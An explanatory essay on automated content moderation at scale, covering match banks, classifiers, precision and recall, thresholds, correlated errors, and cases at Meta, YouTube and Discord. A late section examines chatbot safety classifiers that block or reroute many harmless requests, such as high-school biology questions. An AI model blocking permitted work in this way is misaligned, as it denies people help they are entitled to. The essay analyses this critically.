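# Automated content moderation at scale: unexpected failures, gaps in testing, and oversight

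## How automated moderation works and what makes it unpredictable

Automated content moderation is the use of software to detect posts, messages and accounts that break an online platform's rules, and to act on them, with or without human review. The action may be deletion, a warning screen, a lower place in the feed or a restriction on the account. Large platforms depend on it because no workforce could read everything their users post. People on Facebook and Instagram post billions of items a day, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*.

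Automated moderation began with spam filters and lists of banned words, before the present interest in AI. YouTube announced a system for matching uploads against copyrighted works in 2007, and in 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which finds copies of known images of child sexual abuse. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, began to spread rapidly in 2017, when Google announced that it would train models to find terrorist videos, according to *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025). When the COVID-19 pandemic reduced the number of human moderators, platforms handed more decisions to software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued at the time that this change should be temporary, but six years later it calls automation a permanent feature of how platforms govern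 speech.

Moderation software makes two kinds of error. A false positive is permitted content, or a permitted account, that the system treats as breaking the rules. A false negative is rule-breaking content that the system does not act against. Every operator expects some of both. Here, a system's behaviour is called unpredictable when the operator could not foresee from its tests which posts the system would act against, how many, or when it would suddenly fail.

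### One post, from upload to appeal

Much of the public detail about these systems concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta publishes descriptions of its methods, and the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions, has obtained more details through its cases. In one of the earliest, an Instagram user posted a pink picture with a Portuguese heading about breast cancer and eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. Meta's rules generally forbid showing these but make an exception for educational or medical purposes. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports that software removed the post. The stages below are a simplified route that such a post might take today; platforms arrange them differently, and many posts skip some.

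A keyword rule is the check that takes the least computing power. It tests whether text matches a list of words and applies a fixed action if it does. The text can include words extracted from images and transcribed speech. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from a professional association for people who work in moderation, describes such lists as best for simple, clear rules. A crude list containing the word "breast" would catch the cancer post and many chicken recipes. Platforms also keep allowlists, which shield chosen accounts, such as those of news outlets and politicians, from automatic removal or require a stricter review before any penalty, so how a post is handled can depend on who posted it.

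A match bank stores images and videos that someone has already judged. Comparing whole files is slow, so software reduces each file to a short string of characters called a hash and compares the strings. Changing a single pixel completely changes a cryptographic hash, so this method finds only exact copies. Perceptual hashing gives similar files similar strings, so it also finds altered copies, but it is easier to abuse because a malicious user can craft a harmless file whose hash matches a banned file's. Both methods output only match or no match, and a match triggers removal or review.

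Matching works very well for known images of child sexual abuse, because no context would make them acceptable. It works badly when context determines whether an image is acceptable. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading image about public health, a screenshot of it with a menu bar along the top, and a version in which two small changes of wording make the headline true. The software should catch the screenshot and leave up the corrected version, although both look almost the same as the original. If an image is added to the bank by mistake, the software also removes every copy, as with the Colombian political cartoon described in Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*.

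If the cancer picture is new, no bank will contain it, so it goes to a classifier, a model that engineers have trained on examples labeled, for instance, "nudity" or "not nudity". The classifier scores how strongly the post resembles the rule-breaking examples. It can learn odd associations. TSPA cites a case in which Facebook's software mistook pictures of onions for nude body parts. At Meta, a separate system acts on the score by deleting the post, demoting it or sending it to a human reviewer.

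That second system needs one or more thresholds, the scores above which it acts. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that sent a post to a reviewer at a lower score and removed it automatically only at a very high one. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the same approach, in which the system removes posts that it rates as near-certain violations and queues less certain ones for review. The cancer post scored above the removal threshold despite the words "Breast Cancer" at the top of the picture. After the Oversight Board's criticism, Meta improved the detection of such contextual signals. As a result, an additional 2,500 pieces of content that the earlier system would have removed went to human reviewers over 30 days in early 2023.

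Newer pipelines add an LLM moderator, a large language model that processes a written policy along with the post and outputs a judgement on whether the post breaks the policy. In principle this suits the cancer post, because the model's input includes the medical exception. Meta said in January 2025 that it had started using such models for a second opinion on some content before enforcement. LLM moderators can now also be used in place of the human reviewer.

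Posts that remain unclear go to human reviewers. Meta ranks this queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, so a mild and obscure post may wait behind many others. The reviewer makes a decision and labels the content with the policy it violates. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that these labels then help train the classifiers. Reviewers' mistakes can therefore lead the classifiers to make the same mistakes on a larger scale.

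A removal may also count against the account. The penalty stage sets a sanction based on the violation and the account's history. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists the sanctions for most violations on Facebook: a warning for the first strike, limits on particular features for the second to sixth, and a ban on creating content that lasts one day at the seventh, three days at the eighth, seven days at the ninth, and thirty days from the tenth. Strikes expire after a year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*, but one sufficiently severe violation can disable an account at once. The Oversight Board points out that software works so quickly that violations can pile up and disable an account. A health charity may therefore lose its page as well as its post if a classifier misreads one kind of picture.

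The last step is the appeal. The user objects to the decision, sometimes explaining the context, and the decision is either confirmed or reversed. If Meta finds that the post followed the rules, it restores the post and removes the strike.

### Counting the errors

The standard measures all come from one table of counts. The invented example below shows a system that has processed 100,000 posts under a single rule.

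| | Breaks the rule | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System removes it | 800 | 80 (false positives) | 880 |
| System leaves it up | 200 (false negatives) | 98,920 | 99,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all content that breaks the rule, here 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the system catches, 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of the system's removals that are correct, 800 of 880, or about 91%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted content that the system wrongly flags, 80 of 99,000, or about 0.08%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here 99.7%.

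Accuracy is the least informative of these measures when violations are rare. A system that removed nothing would score 99% on this table. Kayyali warns that a company could tell a lawmaker its classifier is "99% accurate" and have any of several measures in mind, and Meta's figures show how much the choice matters. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at the end of the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The periods differ, but figures like these can describe the same system, as in the table, where the 80 false positives are 0.08% of all posts and 9% of removals.

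Precision is fairly easy to estimate. Meta's *Precision* describes how people re-examine a sample of the content that Meta acted on, sometimes with two labellers and a third to settle disagreements. Recall is harder to estimate because someone has to search for violations among the posts that the system left up, and in the table only about one in 500 of those posts is a violation. A company that publishes only precision therefore doesn't disclose how many violations its system misses.

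Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the operator of the system in the table raises the score required for removal, and the system then makes 600 correct removals and 20 wrong ones. Precision rises to 97%, recall falls to 60%, and twice as many violations stay up, though the model itself is unchanged. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a change of this kind in January 2025, when he said the company's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content". He had to decide which mistakes to prefer, and technical testing could not settle that.

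### What "unpredictable" means

An operator may know its error rates well and still be unable to predict which posts the errors will affect. With precision steady at 91%, for example, it can expect about nine of every hundred removals to be wrong, but it can't identify them in advance. This uncertainty about individual posts is what matters to a user whose post is wrongly removed, because nothing in the published rules would have warned her.

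Both the total number of errors and their distribution can surprise the operator. A global average hides how errors vary across languages, regions and communities, and how they accumulate on particular accounts. Kayyali thinks it highly unlikely that even a hypothetical 10% error rate would affect all users evenly, and cites documents leaked from Facebook in 2020. According to one, the algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". The phrase leaves unclear whether 77% is a share of deletions or of permitted posts, which a table of counts would show. According to another document, automation had taken down only 0.2% of hate speech in Afghanistan. False positives and false negatives can therefore both be concentrated where an English-language test would not find them.

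A system that has behaved steadily for months can also fail suddenly across the whole platform. Meta reported such a failure for the last quarter of 2025. A bug more than doubled the number of false positives during what the company called a very brief period, though its rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent. No one could have predicted the date of the failure from the normal error rate.

Unpredictability is different from inaccuracy, bias and opacity, though they often occur together. Suppose a platform deleted every post containing *shaheed*, an Arabic word with several meanings that Meta has acknowledged is the most moderated word on its platforms. The rule would be inaccurate because many of those posts are harmless, and biased because the burden would fall on people who write in Arabic. If the platform kept its word list secret, the rule would also be opaque to users. Yet it would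 be almost perfectly predictable, because the operator could say beforehand exactly which posts would be deleted and use last month's traffic to estimate roughly how many.

Two systems can also perform equally well on average when one is much less predictable. If the system in the table above handles 100,000 posts a day for thirty days, with 80 false positives each day, it produces 2,400 in all. A second system handling the same posts might produce none for twenty-nine days and then 2,400 on the thirtieth, after a software update, all of them in one language. If both systems make the same number of correct removals, their precision, recall and accuracy for the month are identical. But anyone who used the second system's first four weeks to predict its last day would have been badly wrong.

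Even if a company published every number inside a classifier, the only practical way to learn the score for most new posts would still be to run the model. A bias can become predictable, however. Once an operator has measured the classifier's error rate in Arabic, it can expect a similar rate next month, and it is then choosing whether to fix or tolerate a known fault.

### Size and procedure

Companies usually defend automated moderation by pointing to their size. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), Tarleton Gillespie, who studies social media platforms, observed that the enormity of Facebook and YouTube makes AI look desirable and even inevitable. But he argued that it is not clear we should automate moderation even if we could do it effectively. His argument depends on distinguishing size, the number of users and posts, from scale, which he defines more strictly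 as the result of choosing to handle them all with one procedure that works the same way everywhere.

A platform's size does not determine whether it moderates everything by a single procedure. A very large platform could divide itself into communities with their own rules and moderators, as Reddit partly does, and a tiny forum could run every post through one classifier. A single procedure also does not require software. *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018) describes how moderation turned from an artisanal affair into an industrial process, and an office full of contractors with one rulebook fits that description. Software adds speed and exact repetition, so a misjudgement that one contractor might make occasionally is repeated for every similar post.

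Using one procedure for everybody can fairly be defended as a form of equal treatment, and Meta promotes its newer systems as consistent. Local moderators have their own prejudices, and hardly anyone wants the handling of child abuse images to vary by region. Gillespie's distinction matters more for satire, slurs and political speech, where the same words can mean different things in different places. If size alone does not dictate a single procedure, a platform that chooses one has to justify the errors that result.

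### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Most of Meta's removals were already automatic in 2023, well before language models took on much of the work. The 2026 change affects the work that people were still doing. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are based on large language models and names Accenture among the firms that had supplied human moderators. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a system replaces existing methods only after it has consistently outperformed them in tests, and people still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account.

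By June the shift looked quicker than "the next few years" had suggested. The *Financial Times* reported that language models had taken over about half of all human review requests at Meta. According to heise online's account of the report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), AI was to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The figures came from four unnamed people, according to a Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). That summary dates the takeover of half the requests to 2026, whereas The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. The unnamed sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year, but Meta denies that cost is the motive.

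Match banks and classifiers handle most violations before any request for review arises. The models had taken over about half of the remaining review requests, where unclear and context-dependent posts collect, so people were making less than half of all moderation decisions. These figures describe only Meta. YouTube and TikTok run their own systems under their own rules, and the Meta figures don't show how far either has automated moderation.

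One argument for automating more moderation is speed, because a video can spread within minutes, before a reviewer sees it. Meta said in 2023 that for most types of violation, its technology found more than 90% of the content it acted on before anyone reported it. Meta also says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier coverage was around 80 languages. EFF, which is otherwise wary of automation, sees the main benefit as going to human moderators, who look at horrific material for little pay and suffer serious harm to their mental health. EFF adds that the people hired to train the models face similar conditions, so some of the harm shifts to them.

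Meta also says that its language models make fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Days after the March announcement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, cautiously welcomed the plan in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They accepted that it could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They also asked Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. The 98% figure measures only language coverage, not how well the systems moderate in each language.

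In November 2026, Meta staff told *The Guardian* that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said that some moderation teams have shrunk by half. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports their accounts and Meta's rejection of them. The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The count does not distinguish mistaken takedowns from correct ones, and it may have grown partly because more people knew where to report. The staff and Meta may both be right, because Meta's claim is about the average over all decisions, which can improve while the remaining errors are concentrated in a few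 languages.

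## Why small error rates produce many wrong decisions

Recall and the false positive rate both start from what a post really is and give the chance that the system removes it. A user whose post has vanished needs the reverse: given that the system removed the post, how likely is it to have broken the rule? That probability is precision, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, derives it from three quantities:

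precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all posts that the system removes correctly, and the denominator is that share plus the share it removes by mistake.

If 0.1% of a million posts break a rule against threats, there are 1,000 violations and 999,000 permitted posts. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate removes 900 of the violations and 9,990 of the permitted posts. Only 900 of its 10,890 removals are correct, a precision of about 8%. Wrong removals outnumber correct ones because the 1% applies to a group 999 times as large as the group of violations.

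If the engineers had tested the same classifier on 500 threats and 500 harmless posts, it would have caught 450 threats and wrongly flagged five harmless posts, a precision of about 99%. A flag multiplies the odds that a post is a threat by 90, which is the recall (90%) divided by the false positive rate (1%). In the test set, the odds rise from 1:1 to 90:1, but on the live platform they rise from 1:999 to only about 1:11. To reach 90% precision there with the same recall, the engineers would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.01%.

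Precision also moves when users change their behaviour and the software doesn't. If threats doubled to 0.2% of posts, this classifier's precision would rise to 15%, and if the platform managed to scare off most of the people who make threats, precision would fall. Real prevalence does shift like this. Meta reports that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, because of events in the world. (Meta counts views of violating content, not posts, so its prevalence is only a rough guide to what a classifier faces.)

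In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared how well publicly available models detect hate speech in test sets and in real posts. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four mainly English-speaking Twitter markets, and had three annotators label each one. Hate speech averaged 0.7% of tweets. They scored the models by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The models averaged 87.2% on a suite of tests for known difficulties, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

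Rarity explains only part of that drop. The models also confused hate speech with merely offensive language, which was between 2.5 and 19 times as common, depending on the language. And *NaijaHate* (2024) reports an average precision of 34% on Nigerian tweets, where hate speech was even rarer, at 0.16% against 31% in the usual English datasets. The models in *HateDay* date from 2024 or earlier, and the language models among them were small, so their scores are a poor guide to the performance of LLM moderators in 2026, though the rarity of hate speech lowers the precision of those moderators too.

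### Meta's error rate in posts

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, both far better than 8%. Meta removed less than 1% of all content people produced on the two platforms that quarter, and removed less than 0.1% of all content by mistake. These figures cover decisions by both human reviewers and software, so they describe the whole pipeline rather than any one classifier. The 2026 figures of about 91% and 92% show Instagram catching up and Facebook roughly unchanged.

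Meta gives the volume of content only as "hundreds of billions" of items. Purely for illustration, suppose it was 300 billion. "Less than 1%" then allows up to 3 billion removals, and "less than 0.1%" allows up to 300 million mistakes. Those ceilings turn out to be loose. Meta's own estimate for the quarter, as Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, was upwards of 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 53 million together. The same mistakes look very different depending on what one divides them by:

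| Wrong removals compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| All posts on both platforms (300 billion, illustrative) | about 1 in 5,700 |
| Removals on Facebook | just under 1 in 10 |
| Removals on Instagram | just under 1 in 8 |
| Days in the quarter | about 570,000 a day |

Dividing wrongful removals by all posts gives the risk to an average post, but most posts are things like birthday greetings and holiday pictures that no classifier would remove. If enough of these were added to double the total, the rate would halve even though the number of wrongful removals stayed the same. Dividing by all removals instead gives the share of removals that were wrong, which is more useful for deciding how far to trust a removal.

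Spam dominates an average over all removals, so a single published percentage can hide much higher error rates for other violations. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose, hypothetically, that Facebook removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 5 million threats with 60% precision. Overall precision would be about 94.4%, and anyone who applied that figure to the threats would expect about 280,000 mistakes when there were 2 million. Meta therefore estimates precision separately for each type of violation, multiplies it by the number of removals of that type and adds up the results.

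### The threshold trade-off

An operator who finds 8% precision unacceptable can raise the threshold. The table below shows the effect of doing so on the million posts in the first example. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Violations left up | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8% |
| Middle | 700 | 500 | 300 | 58% |
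| High | 400 | 40 | 600 | 91% |

Raising the threshold from low to middle prevents the removal of about 47 permitted posts for every extra violation that stays up. Raising it from middle to high prevents the removal of only about one and a half. Most people would accept the first tradeoff for most rules. The second is much harder to judge because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

In decision theory, the best threshold for removing a post depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let W be the harm of removing a permitted post and M the harm of missing a violation. Removal does less expected harm than inaction when the probability that the post is a violation exceeds W ÷ (W + M). That threshold is 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong removal, and 90% if the reverse is true. This is why one platform can reasonably use a low threshold for the sexual exploitation of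 children and a high one for rude jokes, and why a company might lower its thresholds in a crisis, as Meta did for some content after the Gaza war began in 2023. The formula only works with a real probability, however, and a classifier's raw score often isn't one. If violations become rarer, a score of 0.9 may correspond to a 90% chance of a violation in one month and a 60% chance in the next.

Meta's changes in 2025 show the trade-off on a large scale. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals were mistakes. It then searched less actively for milder violations and relied more on user reports. Meta said that its mistakes fell by half while the prevalence of most kinds of violation stayed largely unchanged. Engadget's *Facebook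 sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* emphasises the exceptions and the drop in removals. Spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, and removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018.

A company that halves its removals will roughly halve its mistakes even if its software is no more accurate. So the fall in mistakes is weak evidence of better classifiers. The rise in precision, from somewhere between 80% and 90% to around 90%, is better evidence, though a higher removal threshold would also raise precision.

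### YouTube's switch to automation in 2020

YouTube had moved in the opposite direction five years earlier. When the pandemic sent its reviewers home in March 2020, it could either limit automated removals to what the remaining staff could check, which would leave more violations up, or let software remove videos that nobody had checked. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) acknowledges that the company chose to over-enforce and knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

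YouTube removed 11,401,696 videos from April to June 2020, up from 8,988,500 in the same months of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). YouTube said this was more than double the previous quarter's total. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software first detected 95% of the removed videos. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives figures for appeals, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives figures for violent extremism.

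| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Videos removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |

Reinstatements roughly quadrupled while removals roughly doubled, so a removed video was about twice as likely as before to be reinstated. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the January to March figures include the first weeks of the pandemic. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* also records that in June 2020 the company revised its appeal totals to exclude appeals against actions other than removal, such as age restrictions. But a change in counting is unlikely to explain such a large shift in the success rate of appeals.

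The number of wrong removals among the 11.4 million is much less certain. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, or 1.4% of the total, but that is a minimum because users appealed fewer than 3% of removals. If the other removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 5.7 million mistakes. That is probably far too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The counts also don't measure the benefit YouTube wanted. Some of the roughly 661,000 additional removals for violent extremism were correct, but nobody outside the company can say how many.

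YouTube wrote that its reviewers normally cleared millions of videos each quarter that software had flagged. If reviewers in the first example above checked all 10,890 flagged posts, cleared 95% of the permitted ones and confirmed 95% of the violations, about 855 correct removals and 500 wrong ones would remain, for a precision of 63%. If the software instead acted on its flags without review, precision would drop back to 8%, even though the classifier had not changed. During the episode, YouTube softened the consequences by not issuing strikes for most removals that no human had reviewed.

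### Filters on chatbot requests

AI companies face the same problem when they screen chatbot requests. A request classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks a user's request, and often the main model's answer, for subjects such as weapons or hacking. Truly dangerous requests are presumably much rarer than nudity on Facebook, so nearly every flag may be a mistake even if the classifier flags very little.

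*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system at Anthropic that increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the rate to 0.05% of production traffic, measured by shadow testing, which means running a new system on live content while its decisions have no effect. Even at 0.05%, a service with 100 million exchanges a day would get 50,000 flags. If 100 of those exchanges were dangerous and the classifier caught them all, 0.2% of its flags would be correct. These volumes are invented, but with any realistic volumes, most flags would be correct only if dangerous requests were much more common than one in a million.

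In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. This 5% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05% because it counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests. If every session had twenty requests, all equally likely to trigger the filters and independent of one another, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The trigger rate also includes correct triggers, so it isn't a false positive rate.

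OpenAI also reroutes some requests in its coding tool. Its *Cyber Safety* describes the expected effect as "a very small portion of traffic", a phrase that fits either of Anthropic's percentages.

Anthropic deliberately set its threshold low. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the result as a "safety margin", in which the classifiers block requests that the company knows are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. This choice is consistent with the threshold formula. If one dangerous answer is a million times as bad as one needless switch to a weaker model, the filter should act on any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Sending the user to another model instead of refusing outright also makes each mistake less harmful, which lowers the best threshold further. The ratio of harms is the weak point in this reasoning, because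 nobody can measure how much worse a bioweapon would be than a biology student losing an afternoon's work, or how much a single answer would contribute to building one.

The margin also makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. In its account of Fable 5.1, a later version, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not meant to block. By that definition, blocking a harmless question inside the margin may not count as a false positive, although the person who asked it would consider it an error.

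An average trigger rate doesn't show who those people are. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that shortly after launch, a writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got the weaker model. A small unsigned test, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to the model. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards in place. These tests covered certain subjects in one period, and they can't yield an overall rate because ordinary users don't ask about those subjects in the same proportions.

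The concentration in biology resulted from a deliberate choice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and argues that the alternative was to withhold it from everybody for weeks or months. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. This suggests that more work could have prevented many of the earlier blocks, though it doesn't show whether waiting would have been better. However, a classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

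The later Fable 5.2 still runs these checks on every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* (2026) tells users to expect high rates of switching in cybersecurity work. The filters also check files, search results and stored memory, so content the user never typed can trigger them.

### Whether large numbers make errors predictable

If errors are independent, their total becomes proportionally more predictable as the number of posts grows, just as an insurer can forecast a year's car accidents without knowing who will crash. In the first example, each of 999,000 permitted posts has a 1% chance of removal. The expected number of wrong removals is 9,990, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 99. The total would therefore fall within 2% of 9,990 about 95% of the time. With a hundred times as many posts, it would fall within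 0.2% of the expected number equally often. An operator could use this forecast to plan its appeals staff.

Meta's steady precision from late 2025 to mid-2026 fits this picture fairly well. But as Meta points out, a major event or an organised attack can increase removals, and at the same precision, the number of wrong removals rises too. The independence assumption also fails when many errors share a cause, as with the bug Meta reported for late 2025.

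Even where the objection holds, it helps the operator but not the user. At the illustrative rate of one wrong removal in 5,700 posts, a person who posts a thousand times a year has about a one-in-six chance of losing at least one permitted post, and no way of knowing which. That calculation assumes everyone runs the same risk, which is rarely true. In the unsigned test of Fable 5, the filter blocked 36% of the questions overall. A biology teacher relying on that average would have expected most of her questions to get through, but none did.

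## Why one fault can affect thousands of users at once

A forecast of total errors works only if the errors are independent. In automated moderation, many errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together, because the decisions share a model, a rule, a database or a software fault. Correlation lets the number of errors on a particular day stray further from the average, even though the average itself stays the same.

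Suppose a system makes n decisions, each with a probability p of being wrong, and the errors in any two decisions have the same correlation r. If r is 0, one error gives no information about the next. If r is 1, either every decision is wrong or none is. The variance of the number of errors (the square of the standard deviation) is then:

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent errors. The bracket adds a small amount for every pair of decisions, and a million decisions form about 500 billion pairs. A correlation too weak to notice in any two posts can therefore account for most of the total variance.

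With a million decisions a day and an error probability of p = 0.001, the operator should expect 1,000 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so the daily total will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. If the correlation between errors, r, is 0.001, the variance is about 1,001 times larger and the standard deviation rises to about 1,000, as large as the average.

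| Decisions | Expected errors | Standard deviation if r = 0 | Standard deviation if r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | about 32 | about 1,000 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | about 100 | about 10,000 |

As the platform grows, the spread falls from about 3% of the total to 1% in the independent case, but in the correlated case it stays near 100% at any size.

The formula gives the size of the spread but not its shape. For example, r = 0.001 fits a system that makes about 900 errors on each of 99 days and 10,900 on the hundredth.

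### Many reviewers or one model

Two hypothetical platforms have the same average error rate. The first employs thousands of reviewers who judge posts independently, and the second runs a single model. On each platform, users post 10,000 copies of a new protest cartoon that the rules permit. Each reviewer has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a threat, and there was a 5% chance that training would produce a model that makes this mistake.

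The expected number of copies removed is 500 on both platforms. The first will almost certainly remove between 430 and 570, while the second has a 95% chance of removing none and a 5% chance of removing all 10,000.

If the first platform removes the cartoon from a user's account, she can post it again and will probably succeed. If the second platform's model misclassifies the cartoon, neither she nor any of her friends can post it there.

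False negatives work the same way. If the picture advertises a scam and the model classifies it as harmless, every copy stays up, and a scammer who notices can post as many as he likes. Human reviewers with a 5% error rate would catch about 95% of the copies if they saw them all.

Real platforms fall somewhere between the two, since they run many models and their reviewers share a rulebook.

### One wrong entry in a match bank

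A match bank is meant to give every copy of an image the same result, so one mistaken entry can affect them all. In September 2020, during protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest, with three officers beating a person on the ground and a motto that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed it in January 2022. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank for criminal organisations.

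Facebook had recorded three views of the comment and no user reports, so neither its reach nor a complaint explains the removal. Operators can set a bank to scan old posts as well as new uploads, so one new entry can affect years of past posts.

Meta also removed other copies of the image. Users appealed 215 of these removals, and reviewers reversed 210 (98%). Each reversal restored one post but left the image in the bank, where it could keep matching other posts. The user in the Board's case was apparently one of the five whose appeals failed. Meta upheld that removal under a different rule, on violence and incitement, and later accepted that both decisions were wrong. It restored the comment about a month after removing it, and only after the Board had selected the case. It then reversed the remaining removals and the resulting strikes and feature limits.

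The total number of removals is not public. Meta checked the figure and then barred the Board from disclosing it, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching systems. Since many people never appeal, the true number of removals is probably well above 215.

As a safeguard, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image entered a bank of this kind. The appeals give a rough idea of how much protection that offers. Reviewers wrongly upheld 5 of the 215 removals, an error rate of about 2.3%. Two independent reviewers with that error rate would both misjudge a harmless image about once in 1,850 times. If they considered 100,000 harmless images, about 54 would enter the bank, and any one of those could be a picture that thousands of people share. Reviewers with the same instructions are unlikely to be fully independent, which would make the number higher.

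The high overturn rate did set off an alert, but a month later Meta still hadn't taken the image out of the bank.

The Board asked Meta to publish error rates for its banks. Meta declined in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, partly because a later step may resolve an error from an earlier one. That reason is fair for many errors, but here the later step was the appeal, which corrected posts one at a time and left in place the bank entry that was causing the removals.

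### Discord's wrongful bans

A fault can also lie in the connection between two working parts. Discord is a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, many of them gamers. In early July 2026, some users reported that Discord had banned them for posting harmless pictures with grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) also lists spreadsheets.

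GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Discord's software compares uploads with known harmful material and flags those that look similar. Discord knew this would produce false matches, so a member of its safety team reviews flagged content before the company takes action. During the review, the system is supposed to pause the account's uploads, but a bug made it ban the account instead. The bug also kept the ban in place after a reviewer had cleared the user.

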